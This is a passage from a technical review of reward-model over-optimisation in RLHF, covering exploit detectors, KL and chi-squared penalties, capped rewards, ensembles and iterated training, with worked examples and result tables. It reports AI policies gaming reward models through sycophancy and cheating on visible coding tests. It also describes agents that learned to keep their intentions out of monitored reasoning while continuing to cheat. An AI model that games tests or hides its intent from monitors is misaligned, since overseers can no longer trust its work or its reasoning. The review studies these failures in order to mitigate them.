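Beigi and colleagues train a detector on deliberate exploits. One policy, the hacker, learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A small network, the auditor, uses the activations in the reward model's last internal layer to estimate the probability that a response is genuine. The hacker also earns reward when the auditor mistakes its exploits for genuine responses, and the auditor keeps training on the hacker's newer exploits.

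High-scoring responses from the hacker can be good, so the team selects the suspicious ones with

S = (1 − C) · G.

G is the hacker's response's score minus the score of the dataset's preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer scores 3, the rejected answer 1 and the hacker's response 6, G is 1.5. C compares directions in the reward model's internal space. It is 1 if the hacker's response differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does. With G at 1.5, S is 1.2 when C is 0.2 and 0.15 when C is 0.9.

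The team then freezes the auditor and trains a new policy, multiplying each reward by the auditor's probability raised to the power of 2 or 3. Genuine responses kept about 80% of their reward and exploits 5% to 7%. (This works as a penalty only if the scores are positive, since multiplying a score of −2 by 0.05 would raise it.)

The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the model abandons correct answers when the user disagrees, and cheating is how often it games visible tests in coding problems.

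| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Cheating on tests | Problems solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| PPO against InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| PPO with the auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The table also provides an outside test of InfoRM as a reward model, though not as a detector. InfoRM reduced both kinds of exploitation, but helpfulness fell by 14 points. The comparison comes from a team proposing a rival method, which is a reason for some caution.

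The auditor detected exploits with an average AUC of 0.82, meaning that it rated a random genuine response above a random exploit 82% of the time. Among high-scoring responses, it wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of the genuine ones and missed 5% to 9% of the exploits. A detector with those error rates must have an AUC of at least 0.85, so the two results must come from different sets of responses. When exploits are rare, even low error rates can make most flags false. If 50 of 1,000 responses were exploits, the error rates for sycophancy would give about 46 correct flags and 65 false ones.

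The auditor was also much weaker on exploits it hadn't been trained on. An auditor trained on sycophancy detected length bias fairly well, and vice versa, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer between either of these and cheating on code gave an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

### The labels behind the results

For InfoRM's outliers and for energy loss in dialogue, GPT-4 judged which responses were "exploited". Its instructions listed needless repetition, refusing harmless requests and straying from the question as signs of exploitation. A fluent, relevant answer with an invented fact would count as normal, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether the detectors would catch such an answer.

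Miao and colleagues had two experts check 200 dialogue responses, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 97.5%. That agreement means less if exploits were rare in the sample. If they made up 5% of it, calling every response normal would score 95%. For summaries, GPT-4 couldn't identify exploits precisely enough, so the team used InfoRM's outliers as the labels. The energy-loss result for summaries therefore shows mainly that two of the team's own detectors agree. InfoRM, both outlier measures, IBL and energy loss come from overlapping teams of researchers, and Yuchun Miao of Wuhan University is first author throughout.

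Beigi and colleagues took their genuine examples from a preference dataset and their exploits from the hacker. The auditor may therefore have learned partly to recognise where a response came from. Testing it on good responses from a heavily optimised policy would help to rule this out.

### New responses and bad ones

The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a response would be for the reference model, regardless of the response's quality. If the reference model already makes things up, as the Llama model in the rent-seeking experiments does, further fabrication would look normal, and responses that admit ignorance might be flagged as outliers when the model learns to give them.

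Miao and colleagues have evidence that useful changes need not produce the warning sign. Across four models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 classified as normal after RLHF stayed close to the reference model's. But these were chat models of at most 8 billion parameters, trained for one pass over the prompts. Training meant to teach a very different style of answer could move good responses much further from the reference model's.

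### Detectors inside the reward

If a detector becomes part of the reward, the policy can learn to exploit it like any other proxy. Wang and colleagues warn that this applies to stopping rules as well as penalties, though a stopping rule only chooses among saved checkpoints, while a penalty affects every update. They cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read coding agents' written reasoning. The monitor detected cheating well until training began to penalise what it found. The agents then learned to keep their intentions out of their reasoning and continued to cheat.

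Nothing so clear happened with IBL or EPPO. Win rates judged by GPT-4 held up late in training, and GPT-4 found fewer exploited responses, which is better evidence than the detectors' own readings. Miao and colleagues also cite the low MOP of runs with IBL as confirmation that IBL works. But IBL penalises the distance from which MOP is computed, so we would expect a low MOP even if exploitation had shifted to a form that this distance doesn't capture.

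Beigi and colleagues argue that their frozen auditor can remain reliable during ordinary training because it has already been exposed to a hacker policy trained to evade it. This is reasonable for exploits similar to the hacker's, but the poor transfer between code and the other tasks suggests that the auditor could miss a different kind of exploit.

A developer can avoid the problem by keeping at least one detector out of both the reward and the stopping rule, and using it to choose responses for people to read. If MOP jumps to 6% on 1,000 samples, reviewers could read the 60 flagged responses and 60 unflagged ones without knowing which are which. At three minutes per response, this would take six hours and show whether the flagged responses are worse or only different.

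## How well do KL penalties, constraints and capped rewards limit the damage?

Detectors can help developers decide when to stop a run, but they don't reduce the policy's incentive to exploit the reward model. Developers can weaken that incentive by changing the training objective to penalise movement away from the reference model, hold the score at a chosen level, or make very high scores worth less. None of these methods corrects the reward model's errors, and each also holds back some real improvements.

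### The optimum under a KL penalty

For one prompt, the usual objective is a sum over responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].

As described earlier, the best policy reweights the reference model's probabilities:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

To see why no policy does better, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

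J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*.

Suppose the reference model writes an ordinary answer 99% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time, and the reward model scores the rare answer three points higher. The table shows the best policy for several values of β.

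| β | Probability of the rare answer | KL (nats) | Gain in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 4.6 | 3.0 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 makes the rare answer the norm rather than an exception, so a modest mistake in β can greatly change the policy's output. The right value also depends on the reward model, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The probabilities are the same whether the three points reflect a better answer or a reward-model error, so no choice of β lets the policy keep a real improvement and avoid an overrated answer if both are equally rare and score equally well.

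### The penalty in practice

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty while training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size. A larger penalty made gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run sooner would. At a given KL from the initial policy, the penalised policies had higher proxy reward, but their gold reward was not measurably different. The penalty may have discouraged changes that don't affect the proxy reward, so that more of the KL went towards raising that reward.

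Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its own recent version, which slows the drift from the reference model. That indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit KL penalty, and they don't know why.

A penalty that only imitates early stopping can still be useful, since it needs no quality measurements during the run. In Wang and colleagues' rent-seeking experiments, the penalty did more to prevent a fall in quality than to prevent exploitation. In single runs, gold reward fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations with β at 0.001, and by at most 0.007 with β at 0.01 or 0.05. But with β at 0.005, as in the main runs described earlier, much of the proxy gain still had no matching gain in gold reward.

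Some developers, including those of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, have dropped the KL penalty for rule-based rewards. The penalty slows training and may not improve the result, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026).

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small KL divergence does not guarantee a small effect on the score when the reward has heavy tails. A reward has heavy tails if the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

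Suppose that a policy copies the reference model, except that it raises the total probability of responses scoring above t to 5/t. These responses alone contribute at least 5 points to the average score. If P(t) is the reference model's probability of scoring above t, the KL divergence is roughly

(5/t) · log((5/t) / P(t)).

The table compares a heavy tail, P(t) = 1/t³, with a light one, P(t) = exp(−t).

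| t | New probability of scoring above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 nats | 4.8 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 nats | 5.0 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.001 nats | 5.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain its 5 points, or 500, or any other number, with almost no increase in KL. Such a policy is nearly identical to the reference model, so if true quality has light tails, average quality barely changes. The closed-form solution also fails, because Z is infinite however large the penalty coefficient β is.

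The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training would still have to find them. With the heavy tail above, the reference model would produce a response scoring over 1,000 only once in a billion samples.

With light tails, a policy close to the reference model can't gain much proxy reward. If the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's quality rise without limit. Independence requires more than errors that average zero at every level of quality, as an example adapted from theirs shows. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores answers perfectly, except that it adds random errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 to answers within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest scores then go almost entirely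 to answers in that middle range with large positive errors, so the average quality of the top scorers approaches 1 instead of growing without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, which has light tails. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens did too, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, but was extremely improbable. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02 and the KL divergence by 13 nats.

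The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed score suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed. If the error is light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain why gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on quality, which fits the length and formatting biases described earlier.

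### Capped and reshaped rewards

Capping the reward rules out heavy tails, because no response can then score above a fixed limit. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then flattens out. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the raw score r with

r_RL = σ(r − r_ref),

where σ is the function in the Bradley-Terry formula and r_ref is the score of a reference-model response to the same prompt. The new reward is therefore the predicted probability that a labeller would prefer the policy's response. Raising a response from level with the reference to one point ahead adds 0.23 to the reward. Raising it from five points ahead to six adds only 0.004, so the policy has little reason to chase extreme scores.

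Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma2-2B for one pass over about 33,000 prompts. DeepSeek-V3 then compared each trained policy with the starting model on the general instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, correcting for response length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model | Response length, relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 times |
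| Logarithm of a sigmoid, centred on a high reference score | 47.6% | 1.7 times |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

Clipping probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so they rise with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling on the raw score reduced exploitation, and so did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1.

These results are from the end of training, when the raw score had failed completely. PAR barely improved a run's best checkpoint. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, so stopping at exactly the right time matters less. In further runs on Anthropic's helpfulness data, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero with the raw score but held up with PAR. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward, and PAR's benefit was less clear. PAR also helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. This suggests that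 PAR works partly by giving the critic less erratic rewards to predict.

Two members of Fu's team also judged 200 pairs of responses, and preferred the PAR policy's response in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases. An automated judge preferred the PAR policy's response in 68.5%. The team didn't run the same check on policies trained with the raw score.

PAR needs little extra work because one reference response per prompt was enough. How fast the reward should flatten remains an open question. Because the reward flattens, the policy learns little from the difference between a very good answer and an excellent one. Kwa and colleagues point out that this can be a serious drawback when extreme outcomes really occur. For example, capped rewards would give a stock-trading agent no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

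### The chi-squared penalty

A capped reward still lets the policy exploit reward-model errors of ordinary size on rare responses, and making those responses common adds surprisingly little KL divergence. Raising a response's probability from 1% to 50% adds 1.6 nats. Raising another's from 0.01% to 50% adds 3.9 nats, although preference data sampled from the reference model would contain the second response a hundred times less often than the first.

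The chi-squared divergence charges far more for the rarer response:

χ² = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1.

It is about 24 in the first case and 2,500 in the second. It also limits the reward error directly. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives the bound

average error under the policy ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error under the reference model.

If the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the policy's average error can reach 0.5 in the first case and 5 in the second. These limits are attainable. For example, if a reward model overrates by one point a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, and is otherwise perfect, its root-mean-square error is 0.1. A policy that gives this response half the time then has an average error of 0.5.

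Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, therefore add a chi-squared term to the KL penalty. The best policy then satisfies

log z + z = (r − c)/β,

where z is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference model's, and c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Without the second z, this is the ordinary KL solution, and z grows exponentially with the score. With it, z grows roughly in proportion to the score once it is large. In the earlier two-answer example, with β at 0.5, the policy gives the rare answer 5% of the time instead of 80%. With β at 0.1, it does so 27% of the time instead of nearly always. If the rare answer really is better, that caution wastes most of the possible gain.

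Huang and colleagues build the new penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They change one line, replacing log z with log z + z in the loss. They prove that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy that the preference data cover well. Ordinary methods generally need data that cover every policy training might reach. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, and they tested the method on one task, summarising Reddit posts.

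### Imitating the preferred answers

Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers is another way to make DPO more cautious. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive it from pessimism, the principle of assuming low rewards where the data leave room for doubt. In their theory, an adversary picks the reward model against which the policy must do well. The adversary tries to fit the preference data while giving the policy as little reward as possible, so it lowers scores wherever the data don't contradict it. They show that solving this problem amounts to minimising

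DPO loss − w · log π(preferred answer),

averaged over the data, where developers choose the weight w.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three possible answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain only one comparison, in which a beat b. Any policy that never gives b minimises DPO's loss, even one that gives c half the time. The supervised term removes this ambiguity by pushing all the probability onto a. DPO's KL coefficient can't do this, because it changes the size of each update but not its direction.

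In tests with two series of 7-billion-parameter chat models, the combined loss beat plain DPO on prompts like those in training and on the general benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. The theoretical case is less secure, because Huang and colleagues show that the combined loss can lack the coverage guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, meaning that any average of two policies is also in the set. Neural networks of a fixed size don't meet that condition.

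The supervised term also makes the policy depend on the quality of its training data. If a fourth answer were better than a but missing from the comparisons, the term would lower that answer's probability, just as it does for c.

### Holding the score at a threshold

When a reward combines several scores, each may stop tracking quality at a different point, so stopping the run early can't suit them all. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use the term "proxy point" for the value of each score at which quality peaks. They train the policy to reach each proxy point and stay there.

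They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured the line's overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. The average of several other automatic text metrics stood in for true quality. When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They also fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards, and it peaked at a different pair of scores from the peaks found for each reward separately.

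The most successful version keeps the policy close to the reference model while holding each average reward r_i at its threshold θ_i. It uses the objective

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σ μ_i · (r_i − θ_i).

Each weight μ_i is a Lagrange multiplier, which the training code adjusts as it goes:

1. The policy takes a PPO step towards a higher value of the objective, with the weights fixed.
2. Each weight changes in proportion to θ_i − r_i. If the threshold is 0.48 and the average score is 0.44, the weight rises. If the score is 0.50, the weight falls.
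3. If the score stays too high, the weight becomes negative, and the policy then gains by lowering that score.

This version reached higher quality than PPO with fixed weights and a KL penalty, and was more stable when training ran three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

Finding the thresholds took ten preliminary runs, the same number the team allowed for tuning PPO's weights. A variant that searched for the thresholds during a single run of 256,000 steps also performed well and saved most of that computation. Both approaches need measurements of true quality, and the test used a small model with only two rewards. Adjusting the policy and the weights together can also make them oscillate, and the standard convergence guarantee covers their average over the run but not the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe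 LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the update to address this problem.

A later test with larger models was less encouraging. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models of three sizes, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The constraint held the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. A policy can reach the same average proxy score in different ways, so quality can change while the score stays the same.

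### Penalties aimed at unreliable scores

Dai and colleagues penalise only responses that the reward model is unlikely to score accurately. They give the reward model a second output, which predicts the tokens that appear in its preference data. When the policy picks a token that the data don't support, they train the critic to give that token the lowest possible value. Like the IBL penalty of Miao and colleagues, this lets the policy change freely as long as its responses resemble the reward model's training data.

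The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when they included unsupported ones. Dai and colleagues' method reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies, ahead of plain PPO, a KL penalty and the constrained method, but they didn't compare it with reward shaping or a chi-squared penalty. Their method also moved further from the reference model without over-optimising than KL-penalised policies did. It adds little memory or computation to PPO. However, it assumes that the reward model is right about familiar responses, so it wouldn't remove a preference for bullet points learned from the labellers.

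Penalising a single known symptom of over-optimisation can make the policy worse. When Wang and colleagues penalised length to keep responses close to their original length, the policy's win rate over the starting model fell from 66.6% to 60.4%.

Ackermann and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the policy gradient. This steers training away from narrow peaks in the proxy reward, where a small change in the policy would sharply change the score. They argue that true quality should vary more smoothly, so a narrow peak is probably an error. To estimate the penalty's effect, the training code computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it and computes the gradient again, which adds computation to each update.

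The gradient penalty beat a KL penalty in RLHF, as judged by GPT, and in maths tasks where the reward came from rules or a language-model judge. In one maths run without the gradient penalty, the true reward collapsed just as the gradient grew. Periodically resetting the reference model to the current policy also led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate, but the KL penalty then no longer keeps the policy close to the starting model.

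The supporting theory assumes that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete. It also doesn't rule out broad regions where the reward is wrong. For example, if a reward model scores responses slightly higher for every extra sentence, the error isn't confined to a narrow peak, so avoiding such peaks won't remove it.

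## Can the reward model be made harder to exploit?

Besides restraining the policy, developers can try to make the reward model's errors rarer or harder to exploit. They can combine several reward models, retrain the reward model on the policy's latest responses, or choose a better reward model before policy training starts.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same response. If the models make different mistakes, a response that one of them overrates will usually get lower scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of turning the scores into a single reward. The first takes their mean and the second takes the lowest score. The third is

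mean − λ · variance,

where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and developers choose the weight λ. The table applies the three rules to two invented responses, with λ at 0.5.

| Response | Scores from three models | Mean | Minimum | Variance | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.8, 0.2 | 1.33 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 1.01 |
| B | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 1.10 |

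A has the higher mean, so training on the mean would favour it even though one model scores it far below the other two. B scores higher under both cautious rules, but if the low score is the mistaken one, those rules reject the better answer. The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

The cautious rules work only if the models share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. Suppose the third model's scores for this prompt were all five points higher. It would still rank B above A, but A would now win under all three rules. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the reward-model loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

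### Random errors and shared ones

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models in a synthetic set-up like Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. To imitate disagreement among human labellers, they flipped 25% of the preference labels. The five models trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data.

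With best-of-n up to n = 12,500 and reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 75% over the average for a single model. There was no over-optimisation when the ensemble used the minimum of its members' scores or penalised their variance, but there was when it used the mean. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced over-optimisation without removing it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 then prevented it without noticeably lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which limited quality considerably. Most of the benefit of ensembles came with four or five members, and it persisted with larger reward models and more data.

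These results are probably too favourable. The labels came from a gold model with random errors added, so there was no consistent human bias for all five members to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a more cautious conclusion.

They also tested why the members differ. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. For a given task and size, the 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

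Reward models from the same pretraining run gave more similar scores than models from different runs, including on responses that models from other runs scored much lower. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore misses many errors. In one best-of-n test on summaries, a larger reward model compared the selected summary with the starting policy's. It scored the selected summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% with an ensemble of five fine-tunings of one pretrained model, and 90% with an ensemble of five separately pretrained models.

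Some exploits persisted even when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately, because the members rewarded the same habits. After RLHF for helpfulness, about half of the responses contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source text. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

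Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement between the models in an ensemble reflects uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but understates it far from the training data. In the earlier example of answer length, five reward models could all learn that longer is better and overrate very long answers. If their scores hardly differ, neither taking the minimum score nor penalising variance helps.

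Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a matching result for the mean of bounded rewards. As the ensemble grows, the true quality of the best KL-penalised policy approaches what the members' long-run average reward would produce. Any bias in that average remains. In the earlier example of shared errors, the variances were 1 for true quality, 0.5 for the shared error and 0.5 for each model's own. With k such models, the fraction of the proxy gain that is real is

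1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5/k).

That is 50% for one model, 62.5% for five and at most 66.7% for any number. Five models give three-quarters of the possible improvement over a single model, and only models with more varied errors could raise the 66.7% limit.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

During policy training, the code must hold every member of the ensemble in memory and run it on every response. At two bytes per parameter, a reward model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB, so five take 70 GB. Pretraining each member separately takes far more compute, although Eisenstein and colleagues have released their 15 pretrained models.

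*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses a single shared network, or backbone, and gives each ensemble member only its own output layer, which takes almost no extra memory. But the members then share nearly all their parameters, so the pretraining results suggest that they will share more errors too.

Adapter ensembles lie in between. An adapter adds a pair of thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix of a frozen network, and training changes only those pairs. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-32 pair has 1.6% as many parameters. This saves memory, but scoring each response still requires running the network once per adapter.

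Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid the ensemble altogether. They use the vector e that an ordinary reward model computes just before its output layer, and estimate the uncertainty of a score as

U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = c · I + Σ eᵢ eᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over all responses in the preference data, I is the identity matrix, c is a small constant that keeps M invertible, and b sets the scale. Suppose e has two numbers, c is 1, and all 99 responses in the preference data are at (1, 0). M then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. A new response at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one at (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b. The code computes M⁻¹ once, so each response needs only one small matrix calculation.

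In a synthetic test with a 7-billion-parameter proxy, this uncertainty rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. The variance among three 3-billion-parameter models, whose combined size is similar to the proxy's, tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries, and using five of them didn't fix this.

The same team's training method, AdvPO, uses the uncertainty to choose a single pessimistic output layer for the reward model. Among the layers consistent with the preference data, it finds the one that scores the policy lowest relative to a set of reference answers, then trains the policy against that layer. A per-response penalty instead lowers each response's score separately for its own worst case, even if no single reward model could be wrong in all those ways at once. The verdicts in the table come from GPT-4 combined with human labelling, and the remaining comparisons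 were ties.

| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue: wins, losses | Summaries: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31%, 20% | 75%, 18% |
| PPO with the same reference answers | 35.5%, 25% | 55%, 39% |
| Variance penalty, three 3-billion-parameter models | 43%, 30.5% | 77%, 20% |
| Variance penalty, five adapters | 65.5%, 19% | 84%, 16% |

On summaries, AdvPO's lead over PPO shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also uses the reference answers, so much of the gain seems to come from those answers. The comparison shows that one larger reward model can be a better use of memory than three small ones. However, it doesn't include an ensemble of full-size models, so it doesn't show that the last layer measures uncertainty better than such an ensemble would.

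The formula for U assumes an extremely wide network. Like Dai and colleagues' penalty, it also misses errors that the labellers made consistently. Eisenstein and colleagues add that such methods do not account for uncertainty about the pretrained network. This uncertainty was the larger source of disagreement in their experiments.

### Retraining on fresh responses

Ensembles can flag unfamiliar responses but can't determine whether they are good, which developers can learn from new labels. In iterated RLHF, developers collect preferences on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again, as Anthropic's team did in 2022.

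Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning law to predict the benefit. They assume that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k cover a total distance d. Each round gains (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)), and k of them gain

R = d · (a − b · log d + b · log k).

Splitting the run into k rounds therefore adds b · d · log k to the final gold reward. With the earlier example values, a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single round reaches its peak of about 1.8 at d = 4.5. Over the same distance, two rounds would reach 3.0, three rounds 3.8 and four rounds 4.3. The term with a doesn't change, so on Gao and colleagues' interpretation, fresh data would correct errors of extrapolation but not selection on noise. The prediction must fail for very large k, because each round would then be short and the law breaks down at short distances.

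In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each round added preferences on 1,000 prompts and trained the policy for 6,000 steps of PPO. The proxy and gold scores moved closer together with each round, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

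Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked best. Part of that benefit must come from having more data, since 1,000 comparisons is very little. But using newer data also helped. Reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts had no more data than the first one, yet they prevented the collapse seen in the first round beyond about 200 nats. At 70 million parameters, averaging the reward models from different rounds, or their weights, was no better than using the latest model. At 160 million, ensembles performed almost as well as pooling the data.

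Results also depended on the starting policy. Restarting each round from the supervised fine-tuned model was the most robust, though it discards the previous round's optimisation. Policies that continued from the last round rarely recovered once over-optimised, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a point between the old and new weights gave steady gains but couldn't correct the worst runs.

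The levelling off doesn't by itself contradict the prediction, because log k also flattens. In the worked example, the second round adds 1.2 to gold reward and the fourth only 0.5. But the most successful runs don't test the formula, because they restarted each round and so the distances didn't accumulate. The runs that continued from the last policy were closer to Gao and colleagues' assumptions, but those runs failed. This is probably because the formula divides one moderate distance into short rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues optimised past the peak in each round. Iteration seems to help only if developers stop each round early or undo the damage by restarting.

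#### Updating at every step

Human labels arrive too slowly for the reward model to follow the policy continuously. R2M, which Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, updates the reward model at every training step without new labels:

1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the code saves the hidden states from its last layer, the internal numbers behind each response.
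2. An attention module in the reward model combines these hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the response. Their weight grows as training proceeds.
3. After the policy update, the code takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats them as a preferred and a rejected answer.
4. It trains the attention module and output layer on these pairs, with an extra term that spreads the scores within each group further apart. The rest of the reward model stays frozen.

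With Llama 3 8B and RLOO, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%, and responses became slightly shorter. Updating only the output layer, without the policy's hidden states, reached 31.0%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, so the hidden states seem to carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. The method added little time or memory.

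The evidence that R2M limits over-optimisation is less direct. Its policies moved further from the reference model and still won more comparisons, but win rates at the end of training don't show when gold reward peaks. R2M also updates the reward model with labels taken from that model's own rankings. If the model overrates bulleted lists, a list may well become the "preferred" answer in the next update, which would reinforce an error that fresh human preferences could correct.

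### Choosing a reward model in advance

Developers choose reward models by benchmark because a full RLHF run for every candidate costs too much. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark to predict the quality of the trained policy. As described earlier, ordinary accuracy predicts it poorly. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined how much the choice of test pairs contributes to this.

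One study tested 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, where a correct answer gives a clear standard of quality. For each model, it ran best-of-n up to n = 1,024 and fitted the best-of-n law to the true and proxy curves. It measured over-optimisation by γ, the area between the two curves divided by the area under the true one. A high γ means a large gap, not necessarily falling quality. Reward models with a lower γ generally gave better results with both best-of-n and PPO.

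Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a small test set that predicts γ. For one of their two policies, the table shows r², the share of the variation in γ that a straight-line fit to the test score explains.

| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One human solution | One from a GPT-4 model without RLHF | 0.03 |
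| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a GPT-4 model without RLHF | 0.18 |
| Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o answer | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o answer | 0.41 |
| The rewritten solution | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
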